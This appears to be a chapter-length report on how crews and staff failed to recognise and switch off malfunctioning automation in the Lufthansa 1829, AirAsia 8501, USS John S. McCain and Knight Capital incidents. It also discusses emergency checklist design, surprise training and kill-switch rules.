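BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's air accident investigator, describes Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao at 7:48 a.m. with 109 people on board. About eight minutes after take-off, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position, and the value calculated from them stayed at about 4.5 degrees. This was plausible, so nothing happened at first. But as the aircraft climbed and accelerated, the threshold for activating the protection fell. At 8:03 the co-pilot saw something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The threshold was by then 4.2 degrees, so the protection activated at once and lowered the nose.

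As with MCAS, lowering the nose could not reduce a false reading. On the A321 it could even prolong the problem, because a descending aircraft tends to gain speed, which lowers the threshold further.

The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds the co-pilot said the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back, and levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent began. The full pull worked because it selected an angle of attack larger than the one the sensors were reporting. At a higher Mach number, α_max could have fallen below the frozen reading too, and even a full pull would not have raised the nose.

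The commander could now override the protection, but had to hold the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour because the crew still could not disable it. They confirmed that their airspeed reading was correct, searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted. They reset two other flight computers, one after the other, without effect. Then they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians on the ground, who had automatically received the sensor readings.

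Each of the aircraft's three air data units processes the readings of one angle-of-attack sensor, along with speed and altitude. The fault log listed sensor 3, so the technicians first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew tried this at 8:36, and nothing changed. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and that switching off units 1 and 2 would put the aircraft into Alternate Law. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. After the crew did so at 8:59, they no longer had to pull on the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

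The way the computers check the sensors explains both results. They compare the three angles and reject any unit whose value is too far from the average. This guards against one bad sensor, but here two bad sensors gave similar values, so the computers rejected unit 3, which had the good sensor, about a minute after the autopilot came off. Switching off unit 3 therefore made no difference. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers had only unit 1 left and changed to Alternate Law, which does not include this protection. The cockpit has no switch for the protection itself, so the crew disabled it by cutting off its data.

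Both pilots were experienced, with more than 16,000 and 6,000 flying hours, and Airbus's manuals described the protection. But the pilots did not know which switch to use for the symptom they saw. They had time to work it out only because pulling hard on the stick still held the aircraft level.

### From text messages to an emergency procedure

Airbus sent a bulletin to all A320-family operators on 8 December 2014. The next day the European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive that made the new procedure compulsory and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight. The US regulator followed a day later. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) reproduces the text, which gives three signs for a crew to look for:

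1. The nose keeps going down and pulling the stick back does not stop it, although the aircraft is flying faster than the lowest speed the crew can select.
2. In steady flight with the wings level, the red strip for α_max on the speed display completely covers the black and amber strip for α_prot.
3. During a manoeuvre with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted, the black and amber strip moves rapidly by more than 30 knots.

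In each case the crew keeps one air data unit on and turns off two. They do not have to work out which sensors have failed, because the computers drop the protection when only one unit is left. If a unit was already out of service before take-off, the crew turns off one more. The second and third signs allow a crew to act before the nose drops. Flight 1829's commander had noticed the strip rising unusually fast.

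The FAA estimated that adding a new page to the flight manual would take one hour's work per aircraft, or $81,005 for the 953 aircraft on the US register. The order did not require any pilot to practise the step.

Airbus and the regulator knew the remedy before the incident. A page from Airbus' *A318/A319/A320/A321 Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), dated 17 December 2012, has crews turn off two air data units when angle-of-attack sensors are blocked, and EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012) is the emergency directive behind it. Less than two years later, the Lufthansa crew could not look up the procedure by symptom, because nothing in their handbook matched what they saw.

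Frozen sensors can also leave the protection inactive when a crew is relying on it. In November 2008 an A320 stalled near Perpignan in France while its crew was checking how it behaved at low speed, and all seven people on board died. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, French investigators found that the crew did not know ice had blocked the sensors.

As a longer-term fix, EASA (2015) ordered airlines to replace certain sensors, including some made by the company that supplied flight 1829's, after concluding that they appeared more susceptible to bad weather than a newer type. In 2017 the FAA replaced its directive on the procedure with one that required new sensors.

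### AirAsia 8501: a fault the crew could have left alone

Flight 8501 was an A320 flying from Surabaya in Indonesia to Singapore. Its fault was in the rudder travel limiter, which restricts rudder movement at high speed so that it doesn't overload the structure. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, traces the fault to cracked solder in the limiter's electronics. Maintenance records listed 23 problems with the limiter in 2014. Technicians usually reset a computer, ran a test, which the system passed, and closed the case.

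Failure of the limiter does not endanger a flight. The limit stays where it was, and the rudder and autopilot still work. But each failure sounds a chime, lights a caution lamp and brings up a checklist on the cockpit screen. To follow the checklist, the crew use push-buttons to switch two flight augmentation computers, which control the rudder's automatic functions, off and on again one at a time. On 19 December crews of the same aircraft did this 22 times in two flights. Airbus provided a button that silences a caution for the rest of the flight, but in its manual it reserved the button for false alarms. KNKT found that crews had no approved way to deal with a genuine caution that kept repeating.

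The captain had seen another remedy on 25 December, when the same fault appeared on the ground and an engineer cut electrical power to the computers by pulling their circuit breakers, then reset the breakers. The captain asked whether he could do the same if the problem came back. The engineer answered that he could reset whenever the instruction to do so appeared on the screen. The on-screen instruction was to use the push-buttons, but someone who had just watched an engineer pull circuit breakers could easily take "reset" to mean either method.

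Airbus's handbook was also ambiguous. As a general rule, crews in flight had to limit resets to the computers listed in a table. Before acting on any others, they had to "consider and fully understand the consequences". A reader could take this as a prohibition or as conditional permission. A pilot could hardly meet the condition, because no Airbus document described what happens when a crew pulls these breakers in flight.

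On 28 December the crew used the push-buttons three times, and the limiter recovered each time. After the fourth failure, the flight recorder shows a different pattern, matching the one from 25 December, when the breakers were pulled on the ground. The first computer lost power, and the second lost power about 16 seconds later. KNKT judged a circuit-breaker reset the likely cause. The best evidence is that power came back to both computers, because a breaker can pop out by itself but someone has to push it back in. The second computer's breakers are behind the first officer's seat, where neither pilot can reach them without getting up.

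### What the crew lost

Losing both computers removed much more than the rudder limiter.

| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and automatic thrust | Flew the aircraft | Disconnected |
| Rudder | Computers corrected small deflections | Stayed about 2 degrees to the left |
| Bank | No more than 67 degrees | No limit |
| Pitch | No more than 30 degrees nose-up | No limit |
| Angle of attack | Computers kept it below the stall | A stall warning and a gentle nose-down signal |

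Restoring the power did not bring these functions back. The crew also had to switch each computer off and on with its push-button, as now instructed on the screen, but neither pilot did so.

The deflected rudder rolled the aircraft left at 6 degrees a second. For nine seconds neither pilot touched a stick, and the bank reached 54 degrees. The first officer, who was flying, then rolled the aircraft back towards level and pulled the nose up. KNKT suggests he was startled and may have become disoriented. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet a minute, losing speed, and stalled. It reached 38,500 feet and began to fall less than a minute after the second computer lost power. It hit the sea about three minutes later.

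A pilot recovers from a stall by pushing the stick forward, which reduces the angle of attack. The first officer held his stick almost fully back. The captain repeatedly called "pull down", a contradictory order, since pulling the stick raises the nose. He also pushed his own stick forward at times, but the two sidesticks are not connected and the computers add their signals, so the first officer's pull cancelled the captain's push. A pilot can switch off the other stick by holding down a button, and after 40 seconds the other stick stays off when the pilot lets go. The captain pressed his button for two seconds and later for five, and he never announced that he was taking control.

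During the fall the pilots brought the wings and nose roughly level, and the aircraft no longer looked stalled. Both pilots had practised responding to the warning that comes before a stall, but always with the nose high. Here the angle of attack was about 40 degrees even though the nose was level, and the cockpit did not display that angle. The airline's training manual included recovery from extreme attitudes, but the airline had not taught it on the A320. Airbus's training manual stated that the aircraft's control laws made such training unnecessary, which was reasonable only while the aircraft remained in Normal Law.

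Both crews ended up in Alternate Law. The Lufthansa crew had read beforehand that this would happen, made the change in level flight, and got their autopilot back. The AirAsia crew had less than a minute between the fourth caution and the first loss of power, and the slow response to the roll suggests that the first officer did not expect the autopilot to disconnect. They had to fly manually at high altitude, starting from a steep bank they had not commanded.

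### How an emergency checklist is made

With a good checklist, the first crew would have found the answer sooner and the second would not have improvised. US accident investigators had called for better checklists decades earlier. According to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), NASA then began researching checklists and found that pilots misused or skipped them both for social reasons and because of poor layout.

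Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, studied the normal checklists that crews use on every flight. Barbara Burian, Immanuel Barshi and Key Dismukes of NASA examined emergencies in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2005). They emphasize that emergency checklists are harder to use because crews under stress have more trouble holding information in mind. They also point out that real emergencies often don't match the single, clear-cut fault that a checklist is written for.

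The writer starts with the triggering condition, which tells the crew they have the right checklist. It should be something they can see or feel without knowing the cause, such as the nose continuing to drop while the pilot pulls the stick fully back. Airbus aircraft usually select and display the checklist automatically, but only for faults that the computers detect, and on flight 1829 the computers treated the frozen sensors as the good ones. Alerts may also not all fit on the screen. In an Australian incident with blocked airspeed probes, the ATSB, the national transport safety investigator, found that other messages had at first pushed the most useful alert off the display.

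The writer then makes a step a memory item if harm could come before the crew can find and open the checklist. In the 2014 procedure, the word "immediately" appears only under the first sign, when the nose is already dropping. Because stress also makes memory less reliable, memory items should be few and short, like "keep one on, turn off two."

Under Airbus's rules, a crew takes no action on a fault, apart from silencing an alarm, until the aircraft is on a safe path. One pilot then flies while the other works through the checklist. Degani and Wiener advise putting the most critical items as near the beginning of a checklist as possible, since an interruption may prevent the crew from reaching the end.

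They recommend that a checklist response state the actual setting or value, because a pilot can say "set" or "checked" out of habit without looking. Anyone can see whether a pilot has followed "Turn off two", but nobody else can check whether a pilot has followed "Fully understand the consequences", and pilots may wrongly believe that they have.

The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes two conflicting views of how long a checklist should be. In the engineering view, a list that verifies the aircraft's configuration should cover every item, while in the psychological view it should suit the limits of the people using it. In an emergency, the crew may not have time to finish a long checklist. Burian and colleagues cite a Canadian review of 15 in-flight fires in which an average of 17 minutes passed between the discovery of the fire and the aircraft's landing or crash. Swissair's checklist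 for smoke of unknown origin could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete. In 1998 the airline's flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia about 20 minutes after its crew first noticed an unusual smell.

A confirmation step guards against using the wrong switch and against a switch that does not do what the crew expects. Airbus requires both pilots to agree before either resets a computer. The pilot then checks the system display, and for most actions the checklist line disappears from the screen once the step is complete. On flight 8501 the message about the two failed computers stayed on the screen after their power returned, with the remaining steps below it, but by then both pilots were struggling with the controls.

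The last element is a warning of what the crew will lose. The 2014 procedure warns that one of the strips on the speed display may become unreliable, and suggests another flight display to use. But the manual text does not mention that the aircraft will enter Alternate Law and lose protections. Airbus explained this in its separate message to airlines, and the technicians' text to flight 1829 also mentioned Alternate Law. The warning belongs beside the step, because pilots need to know as soon as they remove the stall protection that they must now prevent a stall themselves.

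Even a well-written checklist fails if it does not fit the way crews work. Degani and Wiener argue in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (1994) that designers have to compare procedures with what pilots do, since pilots depart from procedures that do not suit the job. Crews are likely to depart from a checklist that they may have to repeat a dozen times in one flight. After the AirAsia accident, KNKT recommended that Airbus consider giving crews a way to manage repeated cautions.

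### Do drills carry over to surprise?

KNKT recreated flight 8501's fault in two training simulators and found that the button for silencing false alarms would have stopped the repeated distraction. These simulations tested the equipment, but researchers have to surprise crews to learn how they behave.

Stephen Casner, whose comparison of pilots and drivers appears earlier, did this with Richard Geven and Kent Williams in a 2013 study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that airlines have to train for: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike in the familiar form, but less appropriately and in widely varying ways when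 the emergency was unexpected. Differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the gap, because the same pilots took part in both conditions. The researchers concluded that pilots had plenty of practice in responding but little in recognising what was happening and choosing a response.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues in the Netherlands reported a similar result in 2017. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not, and they followed the trained recovery steps less closely when surprised. The first officer of flight 8501 had a similar problem, but his aircraft was also rolling and the captain's instructions were confusing.

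In 2018 Landman's group tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty pilots practised responding to control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised in a fixed, predictable way, and ten practised with the same problems in varied, less predictable forms. All twenty then faced a surprise that required them to apply what they had learned, and the second group did better. The result is useful because drills are easy to vary. But with only ten pilots in each group, a few unusually good or bad performances could change the result substantially, and the test came too soon after practice to measure what pilots would remember months later.

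In a further study, published in 2020, Landman and colleagues taught 12 pilots a short routine for moments of surprise, in which they calmed down, observed, outlined the problem and then took the lead in solving it. Another 12 pilots served as a control group. The trained pilots made better decisions, but the routine sometimes distracted them from what they had to do first. The crew of flight 1829 would have had time for such a routine, because the aircraft stayed level for almost an hour while they looked for an answer, but the crew of flight 8501 needed the first seconds to level the wings.

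None of these experiments measured whether pilots can switch off an automated component that is acting wrongly. In most of the tests, the pilots had to fly out of trouble by hand, using movements they had practised. To disable a component, they must also identify it, find a switch they may never have used in flight, and give up a protection they normally rely on. Surprise would probably impair these steps at least as much, since recognition was already the weak point in the 2013 study, but this is an inference. In a direct test, researchers would freeze two angle-of-attack sensors during a simulator session that the pilots believed was about something else, then record how many crews turned off two air data units, how long they took, and how well they flew in Alternate Law afterwards.

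## USS John S. McCain: an emergency steering button the crew misunderstood

The US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain had a large red button for regaining control of the steering. The crew knew it was there, but many of them believed that it sent control to the rear of the ship, when it brought control to the station where someone pressed it. By contrast, the crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 did not know which switch would solve their problem, and nobody had told the 737 MAX pilots about MCAS.

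Shortly before 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the destroyer turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. For about three minutes before the turn, the bridge crew thought they had lost the steering. The tanker's bow broke into a compartment where 12 sailors slept. The compartment flooded in less than a minute, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*, and ten of the 12 sailors died. Another 48 sailors needed medical treatment.

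The Navy published its account that autumn in *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The NTSB, the accident investigator, followed with *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). Both concluded that the steering had worked throughout.

### Five places to steer from

The McCain received touch-screen controls in 2016 as part of the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which the defence company Northrop Grumman developed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019, report that the system was meant to let as few as three people navigate a destroyer from the bridge. Older bridges could hold a dozen or more.

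Sailors could steer the ship from five stations, according to the final report by Singapore's Ministry of Transport. Four were on the bridge, and the fifth, aft steering, was a backup at the rear. Normally one sailor at the helm controlled both the rudders and the propellers' thrust. In difficult waters, a second sailor took over the thrust at the lee helm, which was next to the helm on the same console.

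The steps for moving control between stations depended on the steering mode. In computer-assisted manual mode, the usual one, the sailors at both stations had to press buttons to confirm a transfer. In backup manual mode, which bypassed the steering computer, any station could take control without the agreement of the station that had it. Backup manual mode was designed this way so that sailors elsewhere could steer without waiting for permission if an attack destroyed the bridge.

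At 4:36 a.m. the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered the ship into backup manual mode. Miller and colleagues write that he had lost faith in the system after months of mostly false alarms. He told investigators that the mode gave a "more direct form of communication" with the steering and that the crew were more comfortable with it, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). Captains of similar ships also used it.

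When Sanchez switched off automation he did not trust, he also lost a safeguard. The AirAsia crew lost their stall protection in a similar way, but by a far more drastic step. According to Miller and colleagues, neither Sanchez nor the Navy clearly understood the danger of using the backup mode this way.

Moving the thrust controls to another station carried another risk. The McCain had two propeller shafts, and their throttles were normally "ganged", so that changing one changed both. The transfer separated them, and the sailor who took over had to gang them again by ticking a small box on the screen.

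### What the button did

The red button's official name was "Emergency Override to Manual". There was one at the helm and another at aft steering. Pressing either button took control from all other stations and gave it to the station where the button was. Pressing the one on the bridge therefore did the opposite of what many of the crew expected.

Miller and colleagues could not establish how the misunderstanding began or why it was widespread. The button's name may have contributed, since it includes the word "manual" but not the station that receives control. The emergency procedure may have contributed too, because sailors went to aft steering to take over when a helmsman reported a loss of steering. A crew member could easily assume that an emergency steering button on the bridge was part of that handover.

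A sailor with this belief can pass a test that asks where the button is and when to use it. To reveal the mistake, an instructor would have to ask which station will have control after the button is pressed, or have the sailor press it and check.

### From the captain's order to the collision

At about 5:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, and ordered the lee helm to take over the thrust. The crew had not discussed this step at their briefing. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before, and could remember splitting the two tasks only once or twice.

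During the transfer, control of the steering also moved to the lee helm. Investigators concluded from the system's records that someone there had probably taken control by accident, although the sailors involved denied touching anything that could have caused it.

| Time | Station that took steering control | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | The rudders centred and the ship began turning left |
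| 5:23:01 | Aft steering | The left turn continued |
| 5:23:16 | Helm | The left turn continued |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering | The rudders went briefly left, then right, and the turn almost stopped |

The helmsman had been holding the rudders a few degrees to the right to counter the current. When the rudders centred, the ship drifted left, and turning the wheel at the helm had no effect. The helmsman reported a loss of steering within about 20 seconds. The tanker was then about 580 yards away.

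The crew noticed the problem quickly but never correctly identified it. A box on each of the two sailors' screens named the station in control, but its green text was only slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document. Singapore's investigators found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had really failed. The crew followed the procedure for a real failure, switching to other steering units and sending sailors to aft steering, where the first sailor reported at 5:21:55.

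The lee helm's takeover had also changed the steering to computer-assisted mode, according to an NTSB passage quoted by Professional Mariner. In that mode, an ordinary transfer back to the helm should have required an action at the lee helm, while the red button required nobody's agreement. The sailor at the lee helm did not know that the station had control of the steering.

A second mistake made the turn sharper. At 5:22:05 the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The throttles were no longer ganged, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, while the right one kept its earlier speed for more than a minute. The ship had been turning at about 0.25 degrees a second, and that rate had doubled by the time the throttles matched again at 5:23:24. The captain could see that the rudders were centred and could not work out why the ship was turning.

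Accounts differ on whether anyone pressed the red button on the bridge. Professional Mariner reports that nobody did. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor on the bridge pressed it just after aft steering had taken over. They say the sailor meant to send control to aft steering but instead took it away from the sailors there. The Navy's timeline fits the second account better, because it shows control returning to the helm in backup manual mode at 5:23:16.

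Aft steering regained control 11 seconds later, but a sailor there had turned the rudder 33 degrees left to test it and had not re-centred it. This pushed the ship further towards the tanker. By 5:23:44 a right rudder order had almost stopped the turn, but the ships collided 14 seconds later.

In findings reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the NTSB judged that pressing the bridge button when the steering first seemed lost would have restored control and likely avoided the collision. The timeline supports this, since at that point the ship was turning slowly, the throttles still matched, and nearly three minutes remained.

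### Training, manuals and sailors on loan

The McCain's sailors were professionals, but their qualifications did not show that they could operate the console. The NTSB found that their training did not ensure they could perform basic functions such as transferring steering and thrust. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching them told a court that he had received 30 minutes to an hour of instruction himself. According to the Navy, the most senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand the transfer procedure.

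The operating procedures on the bridge left out the steps for transferring control between stations. Miller and colleagues report that the ship's manual was three years out of date, and that the lee helmsman told investigators the instruction booklet on the bridge did not match the current version of the system.

Such mismatches were likely because Northrop Grumman kept improving the system while the Navy was installing it a few ships at a time, so the controls on one destroyer could look different from those on another. Several of the sailors who controlled the steering that morning, including the lee helmsman and the petty officer supervising both stations, were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which was under repair after running aground. The Antietam did not have the touch-screen system. The chief petty officer had cleared its sailors for duty based on their earlier qualifications,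 although they had not been properly trained on the new equipment.

The supervising petty officer from the Antietam received no formal training on the McCain, whereas airline pilots get differences training. He told investigators that other chiefs "just kind of went through it a little bit" with him.

The loan only partly explains the crew's ignorance. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, the NTSB notes that permanent members of the McCain's crew also had misunderstandings, and concludes that the qualification process and training had a more fundamental problem. Better instruction for visitors would not have cleared up the permanent members' confusion about the button.

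### Interface, training or a tired crew

The crew misunderstood the red button even though it was a large, prominent push button, the kind of control that critics of touch screens favour. These critics cite the collision in support of their case, and *Bring Buttons Back* (2026), a paper arguing for physical controls, attributes it to steering and throttle controls buried in digital menus. The NTSB did find that the design made the crew's errors more likely. One station could take the steering without the other's consent, the display gave little sign of it, and a transfer separated the throttles.

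The Navy put more weight on the crew's failings. A spokesman told Miller and colleagues that there was no single cause and listed complacency and overconfidence among them. Sanchez and the chief petty officer both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The system had been in use on destroyers since 2011 without a major accident, but this is only weak evidence that its design was safe. A crew would have plenty of time to sort out an accidental transfer in open water, and the incident might never appear in an accident report.

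There is also good evidence that the bridge team was tired and badly organised. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman reported no sleep the night before. Three senior officers had recommended bringing in the Sea and Anchor Detail, a larger team with specialised ship-handling qualifications, before the ship entered the strait. Sanchez scheduled it for 6:00, partly to give sailors another hour of rest. The Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely with that team in place.

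Fatigue could explain why nobody noticed the small green text or the mismatched throttles. It is a poor explanation for the crew's mistaken belief about the button, because sailors still described the system incorrectly when investigators interviewed them after the accident. This suggests that they had either learned the system incorrectly or never learned it.

The interface best explains why steering control moved by accident and why nobody saw where it had gone. The crew's failure to take it back is better explained by poor training. The NTSB named ineffective Navy oversight as the probable cause because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. That is a fair reading, but it gives the design less weight than the evidence warrants. The Navy's own review acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust, and investigators found that nobody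 had clearly communicated these to the crews.

### What the Navy changed

Within months of the collision, the Navy sent instructions to all its destroyers warning of "inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location". It told captains using the system to have one sailor steer and another control the speed, which is what Sanchez had been trying to arrange. In autumn 2018 it also required captains to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control.

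The NTSB made seven recommendations, which WorkBoat's *NTSB Releases Report on Navy Destroyer John S McCain* gives in full. They include training standards that require helmsmen, lee helmsmen and their supervisors to demonstrate proficiency in every function of the system. This is a better test than a captain's signature, since the McCain's sailors had also been signed off. The NTSB also recommended written steps for transferring control between all bridge stations, a technical manual that explains how to gang the throttles, and a rule that crews use computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. Other recommendations covered radio use, sleep, and a design standard for marine equipment.

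In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to physical throttles. An official told USNI News that the throttles would come almost as a kit and be relatively easy to install, with the first installation due in summer 2020 (*Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). Later that year the Navy described a seven-year programme to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens to 32 existing destroyers, as well as to new ones.

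The work was still going on several years later. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Ell, DVIDS, 2023) describes 12 sailors from USS Gonzalez attending a course on the throttles at a Navy engineering site in Philadelphia. The same article reports that sailors from USS Fitzgerald followed in May 2023, before their own ship had the equipment. In May 2025, a crew from USS Delbert D. Black became the first from an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer to train on new ship-control software (Ell, *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*, 2025). USS Ted Stevens, which the Navy had planned as the first new destroyer with physical throttles, completed its acceptance trials in November 2025 (Seapower, *HII Completes Acceptance Trials for Destroyer Ted Stevens*, 2025). These reports do not establish how many of the 32 older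 ships have the new controls.

Physical throttles address the second mistake, because a sailor can see and feel that two levers are in different positions. Only training and clearer labelling can correct a false belief about the red button. While the refits continue, some destroyers will have levers and others touch screens, so a sailor on loan may again face unfamiliar controls. Training a crew ashore before its ship changes over is sensible, but sailors who join later or on loan need the same practice.

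## Knight Capital: a trading firm with no written way to stop its software

The US trading firm Knight Capital had no written procedure for stopping its software when, on 1 August 2012, the software began trading far more shares than customers had ordered. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the software kept trading for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

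Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company combined with another trading company, GETCO, the following July. The fullest account of the morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

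### A reused flag and a missed server

The fault built up over nine years in SMARS, a program that sent orders to exchanges. SMARS split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available and where.

1. Until 2003 Knight used a SMARS function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
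2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Without realising it, the firm had removed the only thing that made Power Peg stop.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated the old function.
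4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On seven servers, the flag started the new code, which worked correctly. On the eighth, it started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

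SMARS made 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

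### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. SMARS had also received some orders for early trading, and at about 8:01 an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening. They named SMARS and the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

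Reading the emails might not have been enough, because the word "disabled" sounds reassuring. Knight also needed someone responsible for finding out why a function it had abandoned in 2003 was producing errors.

Once the market opened, the unwanted trades collected in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop SMARS, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. The program that staff used to monitor positions did not display the limits or send alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could see that something was wrong but could not quickly trace it to SMARS.

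One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. But the firm had no such control on SMARS, no check comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no procedure for halting it.

### Removing the wrong code

Without a procedure for serious incidents, Knight relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

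The staff probably blamed the new code because the trouble started on its first day. Going back to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the fault spread from one server to the others. The table compares what the staff did with three alternatives.

| Action | Servers where the flag starts the new code | Servers where the flag starts Power Peg |
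|---|---|---|
| None (the incomplete update) | 7 | 1 |
| Remove the new code, as Knight did | 0 | 8 |
| Copy the new code to the eighth server | 8 | 0 |
| Disconnect the eighth server | 7 | 0 |
| Disconnect all of SMARS from the market | 0 | 0 |

The new code had been keeping the old code inactive, although nobody had intended it as a safeguard. Switching off a component can spread a fault if that component is suppressing or replacing something worse. The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 also switched off the wrong unit at first, but this had no effect. Knight's wrong guess did immediate harm because its seven servers were still processing orders.

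Staff could have kept customers' orders moving by copying the code to the eighth server or disconnecting that server, but they first had to know which server was at fault. For an emergency stop, disconnecting all of SMARS, they only needed to know that the erroneous orders came from it. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

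Such guidance matters because technicians in this position may be reluctant to cut off the firm's trading. Doing so has an obvious and immediate cost, and the next repair always looks as if it might work.

The SEC pointed out that a simple double-check of the installation could also have prevented the incident, but that check guards against only one kind of mistake. Knight had already made a different kind in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a line to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, or how staff would stop them.

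### What the rules require

Knight was already subject to a US rule that should have limited the damage. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires firms that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed the firm's capital limits. Firms must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify compliance. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed.

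The rule also requires "supervisory procedures" for managing the risks of market access. The SEC held that these must include guidance for staff during an incident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its incident response plans. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

EU law is more explicit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied since January 2018, requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave others. UK firms also have to follow the regulation.

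This function alone would have done little for Knight, because it cannot undo completed trades and SMARS would have kept sending new orders. Knight needed to disable the algorithm itself, and the regulation separately requires firms to have arrangements for doing so. Firms must also have an automatic limit on repeated trades, which disables the system after a set number until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This limit is the closest match to the fault in Power Peg. Alerts must appear within five seconds of an unusual event, but at Knight's average rate SMARS would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, so people alone could not have prevented all the damage.

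The regulation also requires a firm to have a written policy on using the kill function, train staff in its emergency arrangements, and test those arrangements every year. The firm must specify the skills its algorithmic trading staff need, keep their training up to date, and evaluate them regularly. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, need at least a general understanding of the algorithms. They must also be able at any time to use the kill function themselves or reach someone who can.

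Each year the firm must assess its own compliance and run stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must cover the algorithms, the kill function and the monitoring systems. Knight's monitoring program, which lagged under heavy trading, might have failed such a test. But these tests only measure whether the systems can handle the load, so a firm could pass even if its staff would hesitate to use the kill function.

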